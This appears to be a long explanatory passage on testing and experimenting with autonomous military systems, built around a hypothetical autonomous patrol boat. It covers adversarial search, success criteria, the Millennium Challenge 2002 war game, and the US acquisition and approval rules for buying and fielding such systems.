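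Even with a perfect simulator, a search covers only the factors that someone has listed. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports that in driving research, users generally choose these factors themselves, without drawing directly on crash records. A search over traffic, waves and visibility would not have found what the US Navy's drone boat did under tow in 2025. Before the Keyport trial, Mullins's team removed three small obstacles, and with them six factors, from the search because the obstacles seldom changed the vehicle's behaviour. With so few runs, that was probably the right decision, but a factor that seldom matters can still be one of several conditions that together cause a rare failure.

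### Opponents who choose the next move

Testers can go beyond a fixed list of factors by letting an opponent act during the run. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces and AI repeatedly probe a system for weaknesses, using different kinds of attack as testers learn more about the system. Human teams can do the same. A person driving a speedboat around the patrol boat might notice that it always stops for a vessel on its starboard side, and then keep it stopped by staying on that side.

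Bak, Betz and colleagues (2021) automated such an opponent for racing cars in *Stress testing autonomous racing overtake maneuvers with RRT*. They changed how the other cars behaved and kept the rest of the scenario fixed. Their search grew a branching tree of possible races, so it could build on moves that had already produced new situations. It found many collisions during overtaking with every planner they tested, and several times more crashes than random changes did. For some planners, it found tens to hundreds of times more crashes in the second half of the track, where cars seldom arrived in a dangerous state under random changes.

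An adversarial test depends on what the opponent is allowed to do. If the speedboat is allowed to ram the patrol boat from ten metres away, it will win every time, and the team will learn nothing about the patrol boat's decisions. For each failure, it helps to ask whether a competent coxswain could have avoided it. The Department also warns that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats.

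### Surrogates and mixed trials

After a search, the team has to find out which of its discoveries are real, and surrogate platforms can help. The Department of Defense encourages common interfaces so that testers can move the same software between vehicles as different as a foam hobby aircraft and a QF-16, a fighter converted to fly without a pilot. Testers can then replay one scenario on several vehicles to help narrow down the cause of a behaviour. If every vehicle turns late, the cause is probably the software, but if only one does, it may be that vehicle's steering.

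A trial with many real vessels is expensive, so testers also mix real and simulated elements. The Department calls this live, virtual and constructive testing, and flying a real aircraft towards a simulated one is a simple case. Live elements are real equipment in a real place. Virtual elements are simulated, often with a real person at the controls, and constructive elements are computer models that usually run without a person controlling them. For example, the patrol boat could sail in an empty bay while a coxswain in a simulator steers a virtual ferry towards it and a computer adds five simulated fishing vessels.

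The Department advises starting with mostly constructive elements and replacing them as the system matures. This also helps locate errors. If the boat freezes among six computer-generated vessels but not among six real ones, the team can replace them one type at a time until the behaviour changes. The connections between the parts can also introduce errors. A half-second delay in the virtual ferry's position data, for example, might make the boat appear to react late.

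### Recording the system's decisions

Mullins and colleagues found it hard to tell from the outside whether a vehicle had started a new behaviour or whether two different outcomes came from the same behaviour. Engineers can settle some of these cases using the internal records that the Department of Defense recommends. The records are particularly useful for boundary pairs, because the two runs are nearly identical and an engineer can compare them to look for the first decision that differs.

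The team might find in the records that the patrol boat stopped at a gap of 170 metres because its route planner had added the safety margin around each fishing vessel twice. Engineers can correct that error. But if the boat stopped because the simulator had drawn a wave so badly that it looked like a third vessel, the boat behaved reasonably, and the team should repair the simulator before searching further.

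These records are easiest to collect in simulation. On a real vehicle, recording equipment takes up limited space, weight and power, and IDA, the research institute where Tate and Sparrow worked, describes recording machine decisions as an open challenge. A team may therefore have fuller records from the simulator than from the final vehicle, even though it is less sure that the simulated behaviour is real. A roomy surrogate can carry more recording equipment, which is another reason to repeat the most puzzling cases on one before testing the final vehicle.

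## What counts as success and when to stop

Suppose the patrol boat in the harbour experiment stops among four vessels and stays there until an operator takes over. Although the boat has failed, the experiment may have succeeded, because the team has found a situation where the boat gets stuck and may learn why from the logs. The team would learn almost nothing from a flawless run through traffic so light that nobody doubted the boat could handle it.

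In *The Art of Military Experimentation*, McCue (2004) draws on four years as an analyst at the US Marine Corps' experimentation laboratory, where people often confused winning the mock battle with the success of the experiment. The head of the Marine Corps once told the staff about a practice landing from before the Second World War in which the "American" side lost, but the experiment succeeded because the Marines learned from it how to land against opposition. One of the laboratory's analysts hoped this story would change attitudes. But a later experiment pitted a company of defenders against a single attacking platoon, a much smaller force, and the Marines could learn little from a victory on those terms.

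Asking people to predict an experiment's result can help show beforehand whether it will be informative. In an example that McCue assembled from several real experiments, nine teams of Marines were to walk past a sensor hidden beside a trail. A Vietnam veteran predicted at most one detection, a sergeant three and the manufacturer eight. The predictions were so far apart that any result would prove several people wrong. The patrol boat's team could ask a coxswain and a software engineer how many vessels it will take to stop the boat. If everyone gives the same answer and has good reasons for it, the team should probably test the boat in more difficult traffic.

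The sensor registered nine detections, which looked like a perfect score only by coincidence. The analyst compared them with tracks from satellite-navigation receivers that the Marines had carried. One team had taken another trail, and another had doubled back and passed the sensor three times, so the sensor had ten chances to detect a team. It caught seven of the ten passes and raised two false alarms in six hours, a rate of eight false alarms a day.

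McCue's analyst also measured how much the result should change people's minds. She gave each prediction a weight, multiplied it by the probability of seeing seven detections in ten if that prediction were right, and rescaled the weights to add up to 100%. The weight on the sergeant's prediction fell from 20% to 4%, while the weight on the chief of staff's prediction of seven out of nine rose from 20% to 62%. Ten trials were enough to nearly rule out the most pessimistic predictions.

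### Criteria based on learning

An experimental team needs success criteria that are not determined by how well the system performs, rather than a pass threshold. The table gives four such criteria for the harbour experiment.

| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The team answers a question | It can describe how the time the boat spends stationary changes as traffic grows from one vessel to six | The boat finishes every run, but half the position data are missing |
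| The team locates a boundary | The boat repeatedly gets past three vessels and repeatedly stops among four | The boat stops once, in traffic that nobody recorded precisely |
| The team explains a failure | The logs show the route planner rejecting every path, and the boat stops freezing once engineers correct the planner | An engineer has a plausible explanation that nobody has tried out |
| The team rules out an option | A new version of the software spends no less time stationary, even in traffic chosen to favour it | The new version does badly, but its camera was broken |

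The broken camera is an example of what Kass means by a failed experiment, one that does not provide enough evidence to tell whether a change had an effect.

### Ratings and reports

The Department of Defense advises that an experiment's success criteria should be flexible and that traditional rating scales may need careful tailoring. Carlson and colleagues describe the 412th Test Wing's main scale, on which testers rate an objective "satisfactory", "marginal" or "unsatisfactory", mostly according to how many requirements the system meets. Such a scale may not suit an experiment, because the team may have no requirements to count.

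The wing also has a test completion scale, which rates the data instead of the system. An objective is "met" if the team collected enough data for it, "partially met" if the missing data were relatively unimportant, and "not met" otherwise. The same patrol boat runs could therefore result in "unsatisfactory" on the first scale and "met" on the second.

Carlson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a radio link to an aircraft. The test is complete once the team has observed the link for at least 30 minutes, because instability in earlier tests tended to appear within that time. The team separately rates a flight-critical link as good if it is available at least 95% of the time. A link that kept dropping out would be deficient, but the test would still be complete. The completion scale suits experiments better, but a team can collect every planned measurement and still be unable to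 explain why the boat stopped, so it also needs criteria like those in the table above.

If the 412th Test Wing has only collected data for someone else, it can close the work with a "test complete letter", which, unlike a technical report, contains no analysis, ratings or conclusions. For experiments, the Department of Defense wants a report that answers the experiment's question, and suggests that the report's recommendations might include working with operational testers to connect experimentation with acquisition.

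McCue is wary of the "quicklook" report that analysts must write within a day or two. Organisers press for a statement that the experiment met all its objectives and that the American side won, and people who have read the quicklook may not read the full report. McCue advises describing what the team did and saying little about what it means. In the sensor example, the quicklook gave a success rate of 100%.

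### Which mistakes to tolerate, and when

How sure a team needs to be depends on what happens after a mistake. Kass advises experimenters to accept some false positives (proposals that look useful but are not) early on. An invented example shows how this can help. Engineers propose 20 changes to how the patrol boat handles traffic, 5 of which would help. A strict first experiment keeps 60% of the helpful changes and 5% of the useless ones. A lenient one keeps 90% of the helpful changes and 40% of the useless ones. The team can follow the lenient experiment with a larger one that keeps 90% of the helpful changes it receives and 10% of the useless ones.

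| Procedure | Helpful changes kept, out of 5 | Useless changes kept, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict experiment only | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Lenient experiment only | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Lenient experiment, then the larger one | 4.1 | 0.6 |

On average, the two-step procedure keeps more of the helpful changes than the strict experiment does, and slightly fewer of the useless ones. It requires a second experiment on ten or eleven changes. The calculation assumes that errors in the two experiments are independent. If both use a simulator that gives the boat the exact position of every vessel, a change that works only with exact positions will pass both.

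A final approval cannot rely on a later experiment to correct its mistakes. Kass writes that no single experiment in a campaign has to "carry the entire weight of the decision", but the evidence for an approval does. The Department of Defense expects testing to continue after an autonomous system enters service, partly because many serious failures are very rare. Testers may therefore still discover a mistaken approval, but by then the boat may have hit someone. Rejecting a good system also does less harm at this stage, because a programme whose boat fails its final test will usually repair it and try again.

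### Estimating what remains unseen

A team that has answered its question may still wonder how many other behaviours the boat has in store. It can estimate the chance of meeting a new one from its records:

chance that the next run shows a new behaviour ≈ number of behaviours seen exactly once / number of runs

If the team sorts 200 runs by what the boat did and finds 6 behaviours that appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new behaviour is 6/200, or 3%. If the team shuffled the 200 runs, the last one would have a 6 in 200 chance of showing a behaviour that the other 199 do not, because 6 of the runs show a behaviour that appears only once in the whole set. If the next run is like the others, it has about the same chance of showing something new.

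A 3% chance of seeing a new behaviour in each run gives the team about a 78% chance of seeing at least one in its next 50 runs. The 3% estimate is imprecise. If five other behaviours appeared exactly twice, the standard error is roughly two percentage points by a standard approximation, so the true figure could easily be 1% or 6%.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent, and the team draws their conditions at random from one fixed mix.
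- The boat's software and equipment stay the same throughout.
- Each run counts as one behaviour, and the team settles the categories before counting. If an analyst later splits "stops and waits" into finer types and the number seen once rises from 6 to 11, the estimate rises to 5.5% with no change in the boat.
- The mix of conditions resembles real use, if the team wants to apply the estimate to operations.

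An adaptive search breaks the first assumption because it uses earlier results to choose later runs. A team that has searched for performance boundaries should therefore base the estimate on a separate block of random runs. The estimate also doesn't distinguish one unseen behaviour with a 3% chance from thousands of very rare ones, or a harmless detour from a collision.

The team can check the estimate by freezing its list of known behaviours and making 200 fresh random runs. If none of them shows a new behaviour, the formula behind the boat's 16-run test gives 95% confidence that the chance of a new behaviour in any one run is below 1.5%. That limit is useful for an experiment but far too weak to rule out a rare catastrophe.

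### Performance growth curves

A programme that keeps repairing its system will also want to know whether the system is improving fast enough. The Department of Defense suggests plotting major and minor failures, losses of control or incorrect decisions over time, then fitting a curve to predict when performance will reach a suitable level. It borrows the idea from reliability engineering, where a common model is

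total failures after t hours = a × tᵇ

If b is below 1, failures become less frequent as testing and repair continue. Suppose operators have to take over the patrol boat 20 times in the first 100 hours and 40 times in the first 400. Takeovers have doubled while hours have quadrupled, so b is 0.5 and a is 2. The slope of the curve gives the current rate, which at 400 hours is one takeover every 20 hours. The average over the whole period, one every 10 hours, makes the boat look worse than it now is. If the navy wants no more than one takeover every 50 hours, the model predicts that the boat will reach that rate after a total of 2,500 hours.

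That prediction is sensitive to small changes in the data. If there had been 44 takeovers in the first 400 hours instead of 40, the same calculation would give about 5,600 hours. The Department warns about poor choices of model, imprecise estimates and systems too complex for a simple curve. It also notes that most models do not account for changes in the environment.

Changing environments are a particular problem in experimentation, because the team changes the conditions on purpose. If the team gets better at finding difficult traffic, takeovers will become more frequent even while the boat improves. Moving to a quiet bay will improve the curve even if the software stays the same. The team can reduce this problem by rerunning a fixed set of scenarios on every software version and plotting only those results, although engineers may then tune the boat to those scenarios. The curve also cannot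 be used to predict kinds of failure that have not yet occurred.

### Deciding when to stop

Many experiments end when the money or the range time runs out. McCue notes that military experimenters can seldom repeat an event that went wrong. A data plan should therefore link each question to the events and measurements needed to answer it. If an organiser wants to cancel the afternoon's runs, the analyst can then say at once which question will go unanswered.

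A stopping rule for the harbour experiment might end the search once the boat has got past a given number of vessels ten times and stopped ten times with one more vessel present. It might also set a limit of 40 runs on the water. The report should state which condition ended the work, because a team that used all 40 runs may not have found a boundary.

The team should decide before testing starts when it will stop, rather than stopping once the results look good. Suppose two versions of the boat's software are equally good, and the team compares them after each of five equal blocks of runs. If it stops as soon as a standard test shows a difference at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. It can keep that chance at 5% by comparing the versions only once, at the end, or by planning the intermediate comparisons beforehand and requiring stronger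 evidence at each.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Flexible criteria can be abused, because a team that decides afterwards what it was trying to achieve can call any result a success. Millennium Challenge 2002 is a good case for examining this objection, although it did not test autonomous systems. It was a war game in which people commanded real and simulated forces from 24 July to 15 August. More than 13,500 American service members took part, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The National Security Archive (2024), which collects declassified documents, puts the cost at $250 million.

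In Millennium Challenge 2002, the American "Blue" side tested a concept called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing "Red" force and wrote *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024. He quotes the organisers' analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. The experiment would therefore succeed whether the concept worked or needed rewriting, and the definition did not include rejecting it.

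War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that before the exercise General Kernan, head of Joint Forces Command, promised free play in which the opposing force, Red, could win. Red then struck Blue's fleet first. A retired naval officer assessed the simulated damage and counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. The exercise's control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the group based its figure on the ships Blue needed to continue. The naval officer later corrected for a fault in the simulation that had favoured Red, but this reduced the count of lost ships by only one.

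From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to Red's chief of staff. Van Riper's report reproduces messages in which controllers arranged for Red's air defences to switch on their radars so that Blue could strike them, and planned to turn the defences off if that did not work. When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the control group had Red script a surrender on two of them. Blue also fired 117 missile interceptors in a scenario set in 2007, although the navy did not expect its first 50 until 2008. Van Riper judged that nobody should draw any conclusions from Blue's apparent success in missile defence.

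Kernan defended the constraints on the opposing force at a September briefing, in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the force was free-thinking but not unconstrained, because the organisers had limited time and had to use live troops while they were available. Live forces, unlike simulated ones, were not easy to reset. War on the Rocks puts the window for the live assault at 36 hours. Kernan also said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that the other two, on analysing an adversary and on using all the instruments of national power against it, needed more work.

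The command therefore did not approve everything. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* reported that no concept received a failing grade, which led some people to ask whether the exercise had gone far enough. Both accounts fit the analysis plan, which also counted concepts that needed refinement as successes.

The organisers had good reason to restore the fleet and carry on, since it was lost in the first days and thousands of troops were waiting. They could have recorded the attack as one result and treated everything afterwards as a new trial or as training. Their mistake was to assess the concepts using events whose outcomes the controllers had arranged.

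Van Riper was an aggrieved participant, so his report warrants some caution, but the controllers' own messages support the claim of scripting. The report is also more measured than the story's reputation suggests. Van Riper goes through the restrictions one at a time, usually gives the organisers' reason, and estimates how much each affects the assessment, from "minor" to "very significant". Any experimental team could usefully keep such a record during its experiment.

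### Keeping flexible criteria honest

A team can avoid this abuse by letting its standard for the system change while keeping its standard for the experiment fixed. After a few runs in the harbour, the coxswain may persuade the team that waiting is often wiser than pushing through, and the team may then judge the boat differently. But it still has to report how the boat's choices changed with traffic, because that was the question. The Department of Defense's advice on experimentation does not explain how to keep such questions from changing during the experiment.

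Before the first run, the team should write down the question, the data it will collect, the stopping rule and the result that would make it abandon an idea. The Millennium Challenge analysis plan did not specify such a result. When equipment fails during an experiment, people often suggest changing the objectives to match what happened, and McCue thinks this goes too far. The analyst should report what failed and what the team can still learn from the rest of the experiment.

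The team also has to report the questions it could not answer. McCue's laboratory planned some experiments with about 50 objectives. It expected events to support only a third to a half of them, because participants often ignored the plan. This was a sensible response to unpredictable people, but testing so many objectives creates many chances for a false success. If a team makes 50 comparisons at the 5% level and none of the changes has an effect, it should still expect two or three apparent effects, and reporting only those would mislead readers.

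Experimenters who fix their question in advance can still learn from surprises. McCue thinks the greatest benefit of the Marines' Urban Warrior experiments was the unplanned discovery of a deficiency in training for urban combat. But McCue rejects the idea that experimenters can do without hypotheses and wait for discoveries. McCue's outline for a full report puts unforeseen events in their own section, separate from the planned analysis.

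The patrol boat's team could use the same arrangement. If the team notices during the traffic runs that the boat hesitates near red buoys, it should report this as an exploratory finding and give the number of runs in which it happened. The team should call the finding confirmed only if it then predicts how often the boat will hesitate near red buoys and near green ones, and new runs match the prediction.

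## Which decisions each kind of result can support

Suppose the harbour experiment clearly shows that the patrol boat gets past three vessels but stops among four. An engineer can act on that result the same day, but an official deciding whether to buy 200 boats may not be able to, however well the team ran the experiment, because US law can require different evidence for such a purchase.

Programme managers have to plan which test information will support each major decision. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a reference page on a programme's overall test plan, they do this in a table called the Integrated Decision Support Key, which also sets out what people already know about the system, what they still need to know and by when. The table below covers the main US decisions under the rules of late 2026.

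| Decision | Who usually decides | Evidence needed | Do experimental results suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, change or drop a concept | The experiment's sponsor | Whatever answers the sponsor's question | Yes |
| Write or revise a requirement | The armed service | What users need and what the technology can do | For the second part only |
| Choose a vendor | A contracting official | Results that bear on criteria announced beforehand | Sometimes, if the vendors faced the same conditions |
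| Start a development programme | The programme's decision authority | Technical risk, cost, schedule and a test plan | For technical risk only |
| Buy in quantity (major programmes) | The programme's decision authority | A completed operational test and an independent report | No |
| Field | The service and the decision authority | Depends on the acquisition route | Seldom alone |
| Approve an autonomous weapon | Three senior Pentagon officials | Verification and realistic testing | No |

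### Continuing, changing or dropping a concept

No law sets a minimum amount of evidence for dropping an idea, and a mistake costs little while the project is small. The Pentagon's October 2022 prototyping guidance, excerpted in Defense Acquisition University's *Prototyping*, recommends using the simplest and cheapest model that can show whether an approach has value. If the model fails, the team changes it and tries again, or decision makers turn to something else.

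The guidance calls for each project to have a purpose statement that says what decision lies ahead, what data the project will produce and how the data will inform the decision. It also advises teams to answer one question at a time, because people may otherwise apply data to the wrong question. The harbour experiment tested when the boat stops making progress. It did not test whether the boat can find a smuggler at night, though a busy official might take a good report as a sign that it can.

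The test setting also has to suit the decision. Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Demonstrate* quotes guidance that accepts a laboratory bench or a wind tunnel for some decisions, but calls for service users and representative conditions if the prototype may go into operational use. If the patrol boat's route planner freezes in light simulated traffic, that result is enough to send it back to the engineers, but if it copes, the result only supports moving on to a harder test.

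Companies and the department often want different things from a prototype, so a decision to drop one can be contentious. *From Breakthroughs to the Battlefield* (Seraphin and Halcrow, 2025) reports a survey of more than 200 people, mostly from industry. Nearly 40% ranked a prototype's move into a formal acquisition programme as the most important measure of success, but the department's prototyping guidebook does not formally list that move among the benefits of prototyping. A company may see a dropped prototype as a lost sale even if the sponsor considers it an inexpensive lesson. The company therefore has a reason to present a few good exploratory runs as evidence that its boat is ready.

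### Writing and revising requirements

Experiments are well suited to informing requirements because they show what a system can do before its requirements are written. Under a 2019 Army directive on rapid prototyping and fielding, reproduced by Defense Acquisition University, requirements are expected to change during a programme. The office responsible for a requirement is to revise it in light of test results, in a cycle of testing, learning and fixing. Similarly, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026), a defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, would have the department use prototyping and experimentation, along with market research and competitive analysis, to set cost and performance targets for eight categories of low-cost missiles and interceptors.

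The services have also gained more control over their own requirements. According to Field's *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (2025), the defence act of December 2025 moved the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers, away from approving individual service requirements and towards gaps that affect several services. Field expects faster decisions but warns that the services may diverge on equipment they share.

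An experiment can still mislead the people who write a requirement. After the harbour runs, they might require safe passage among three vessels because the boat can do it. If the harbours where the navy works usually have six, the boat would pass its certification test and be no use there. The experiment shows what is achievable, but the writers need traffic records and advice from experienced coxswains to find out what the navy needs.

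### Choosing a vendor and starting a programme

US law states a preference for competing prototypes, where practicable and affordable, before Milestone B, the decision that starts full development. Officials may then compare the prototypes' results, which is risky after a small trial because equally reliable prototypes can score differently by chance. Suppose two companies each send a boat through ten harbour passages, and one succeeds nine times and the other seven. If both boats really succeed 80% of the time, a gap of two or more would still appear in about 39% of such trials.

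The comparison is even less useful if the team changed the scenarios as it learned, as experimenters usually do. The second boat might have faced harder traffic because the team had learned from the first where to look for problems. To use the results, a contracting official needs the same conditions for both boats, frozen software, and criteria that the companies knew beforehand. A vendor trial therefore uses many of the same methods as certification testing, even though it doesn't certify either boat.

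According to Field, the 2025 act extends "other transactions", flexible agreements outside much of ordinary procurement law, to more uses, including experimentation. The act also requires stronger justification for awarding a follow-on contract without competition, so a company that does well in an experiment cannot count on getting the production contract.

To start a programme, the decision authority needs to know more than whether the technology works. According to the Pentagon's prototyping guidance, prototypes can expose integration and reliability problems and show what drives cost. But the harbour experiment used one carefully maintained boat for a few weeks. The authority could learn a good deal from it about the risk in the route planner, but almost nothing about the price of the fiftieth boat or how often its engines will need repair.

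The 2025 act also changes who makes these choices by establishing portfolio acquisition executives, who oversee a group of related programmes and can make trade-offs among them. An executive with two boat programmes could use an experiment to decide which to favour, but Field notes that these officials still work within existing service budgets and legal limits.

### Buying in quantity

Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads DOT&E, approves the test plan in writing before testing starts and decides how many units the programme must buy for the tests. Afterwards, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the tested items are effective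 and suitable for combat. The department can make its final decision on full-rate production only after the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees in Congress have received the report.

Two rules keep most experiments from meeting this condition. An assessment based only on simulation, computer modelling or programme documents does not count, so simulated harbour passages would not be enough on their own, however many were run. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test either, except in roles they would have when the system is used in war. In an experiment, the manufacturer's engineers are often in the control room correcting the software.

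The barrier has gaps, however:

- The department needs a completed test and a report, but the report need not be favourable. It may lawfully go ahead with a system that the Director has found ineffective, although the defence committees in Congress will have received that finding.
- The rule applies to production beyond the first batch. Officials can buy the first batch on weaker evidence.
- The department can put a system into operational use before the full-rate decision. The Director then has to report as soon as practicable, which may be after the system is in service.
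- A cheap system may not qualify as a major programme. The Director can still place it under oversight, for example because it provides a critical capability or because Congress has taken a strong interest.

Defense Acquisition University quotes a policy that lets a service's operational test agency rely on integrated testing for early production and fielding decisions that the statute does not cover. Experimental results can contribute if the agency helped plan the runs and trusts the data. Under the same policy, integrated testing does not replace the statutory test. The U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs* also requires certain systems to complete realistic survivability testing before production goes beyond the first batch.

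Congress has not amended the main rule, section 4171, since 2021, according to an online copy of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* last checked for updates on 12 November 2026. But section 218 of the 2025 act, printed with it as a statutory note, creates an alternative test pathway. Field describes the pathway as open, though not guaranteed, to certain software programmes and fast-moving capabilities. The Senate committee's 2026 bill would replace the provision's reference to "software and covered hardware" with a reference to programmes on the software acquisition pathway. If Congress adopts that wording, the patrol boat's autonomy software would probably have a stronger case for using the alternative test pathway than the boat itself.

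### Fielding by the faster routes

A programme on the "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping must go through an operational demonstration if it wants to field its prototype. Congress wrote the route into permanent law in the defence act for 2025. A programme can now keep improving a capability after fielding it without starting a new programme, according to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*.

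The service's operational test agency plans and conducts the demonstration with representative units, missions and surroundings. Service personnel operate the system with as little contractor help as possible and, where practicable, carry out a whole mission, from planning to post-mission work. If the demonstration will support fielding or a move to another acquisition route, DOT&E must approve the plan first. These details come from a 2020 instruction that Defense Acquisition University quotes. An instruction from December 2024 now governs operational testing, so some of the procedure may have changed.

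In a demonstration of the patrol boat, ordinary sailors might plan a night patrol, launch the boat, supervise it through the harbour mouth, respond to a suspicious contact and bring the boat home. The harbour experiment covered one part of that mission, with engineers standing by. It could still save time, because the policy allows a demonstration to consist of several smaller events. A later block of harbour runs could be one of them if the test agency helped design it, froze the software and put its own sailors at the controls.

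Fielding a system on this route often means that someone has knowingly accepted a risk. The Army directive allows decision makers to accept risk to field new technology sooner, and under it an independent evaluator tells them about the risks, the limits of the testing and any requirements the tests did not address. A 2019 Air Force memorandum called for major risks to be eliminated by the end of testing, leaving only moderate or minor ones. Neither rule exempts a large programme from the statute. An Army programme on this route that meets the legal criteria must complete operational testing before its production exceeds the equivalent of a first batch.

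Programmes on the separate pathway for software must show within a year of first spending development money that their software is viable for operational use, and then deliver new capability at least once a year. The *DT&E of Software Guidebook*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, advises testers to introduce operationally relevant conditions early and to use those early tests towards the aims of independent operational testing. The office also wants testing and certification organisations to reuse one another's results as far as they can.

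Experimental results probably matter most here, since a team can withdraw a bad release and issue another within days. That argument is much stronger for a planning tool on an office computer than for software that steers a boat, where a collision may be the first sign of a bad release. Congress may also want changes. A section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would withhold some funds until the department reports on the pathway and revises its implementation.

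### Approving an autonomous weapon

If the navy arms the patrol boat and the boat can select and engage targets by itself, DoD Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review and approve it twice. If an operator ashore selects each target, the boat counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need this special approval.

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, have to approve the weapon before formal development. They judge the design and the plans for testing it. An experiment on an unarmed boat could help them by showing the conditions in which the autonomy becomes unreliable, which the test plan should then cover.

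In the senior review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research. The reviewers now need evidence from verification and from realistic developmental and operational testing that the weapon works as intended against an adversary who adapts. They also have to consider how likely an unintended engagement is and what its consequences would be. A harbour experiment with no fixed pass criterion can't settle these questions. The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, such as certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

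An approved weapon may need another review if its algorithms, mission, intended targets or operating environment change substantially. For example, if a boat approved for patrolling a harbour showed promise in experiments as a convoy escort, those results would be a reason to request a new review.

The directive dates from January 2023. A section of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as of May 2026, would order the department to revise it. The revised policy would base its requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation on risk. It would also extend to AI systems that materially influence decisions about using force, even if they do not fire anything themselves.

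DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It is binding, unlike the 2025 guidebook on experimentation, and it covers unarmed systems as well as weapons. The senior officials who review a weapon decide whether the department should have it, while testers who follow the manual find out whether typical users can accomplish a mission with it. The officials' approval and favourable test results can't substitute for each other. The manual may soon change because the department plans to revise its weapon-testing policies.

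### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to stop using contractor support. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Director's legal duties did not change, so the office still has to approve test plans and report on major programmes with about half the staff. The easiest work to give up is work that no statute requires, such as studies across several services and early advice to programmes. An experimental team would use that advice to find out which of its data an operational tester could later accept.

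Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead the reduced office, described a broader role for it, telling senators that it should focus on "accelerating advantage beyond merely validating programs", according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation*. Henninger also favoured more automation and closer integration of developmental and operational testing. Those changes could bring experimental data into formal evaluations sooner, but setting them up takes skilled people.

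According to Field, Congress dropped several of the more disruptive proposals from the acquisition reforms of late 2025 and left much of the rest to the department, so much of their effect depends on how officials use their new discretion. The act containing the reforms also adds some oversight of testing.

In January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum that treats testing and certification, along with contracting and data-sharing rules, as possible obstacles to fielding AI. It creates a body that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum's reasoning is that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than fielding imperfect systems.

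A waiver under the memorandum cannot remove the operational test in section 4171, because the test is required by law. Most of the other rules here are department policy, including the December 2024 manual and the detailed procedure for operational demonstrations. Directive 3000.09 is also policy, although since 2023 Congress has required the department to notify it of changes. An autonomous system too small to count as a major programme could therefore lose most of its formal testing without a vote in Congress. Many of the new drones and drone boats are cheap enough to fall into this group.

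### The dispute over speed and independent testing

Reformers start with how long US programmes take. The House Armed Services Committee called the acquisition system "too slow, rigid and bureaucratic" in a report quoted in *FY26 NDAA Text Outlines Acquisition Reform*, published by AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics. The complaint is supported by GAO's finding that programmes take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, and by the Defense Science Board's finding that requirements can be out of date by the final operational test. The reformers' best single example is the Predator drone, which commanders wanted despite its poor evaluation.

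None of this shows that operational testing causes much of the delay. GAO found in 2015 that DOT&E's oversight had led to few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule. When a programme slips after a bad test, it is usually because engineers need time to repair a fault that would still exist without the test. The reformers' case is stronger when the delay comes from waiting for test ranges, simulators or approvals, or when testers measure a system against outdated requirements.

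Critics worry that officials will treat a promising trial as proof and buy a system before anyone has verified it. This is an old dispute. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* reported that Michael Gilmore, an earlier test director, insisted that operational tests could not sacrifice rigour to save time and money, at a time when Congress was looking for officials who slowed programmes down.

The F-35 fighter is the critics' clearest evidence of early buying. By March 2024, when the department approved full-rate production, the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft to the United States and its allies, all from "low-rate" production. The test required by law took place before the approval, but by then its result could hardly affect whether the aircraft entered service. Reformers can also cite the case, because testers had waited years for a simulator they needed to finish the work. On either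 reading, the legal barrier protected buyers much less than its wording suggests.

The evidence on both sides is thinner for autonomous systems. When two drone boats collided off California in 2025, the Navy was already buying one of the models in quantity. This fits the critics' account, but the collision happened in a test, where an accident is preferable to one in the field. No published audit yet compares autonomous systems that went through full operational testing with similar ones that reached the field faster.

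Much of the disagreement depends on how much it costs a service to correct a mistake. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an operational test will reveal a fault in every patrol boat, and that repairing the hull costs $200,000 a boat. If the navy buys 100 boats before the test instead of 10, its expected repair bill rises from $0.6 million to $6 million. The extra $5.4 million may be worth paying to have 90 more boats early if a war is close. If a $2,000 software update can fix the fault, the expected extra cost falls to $54,000.

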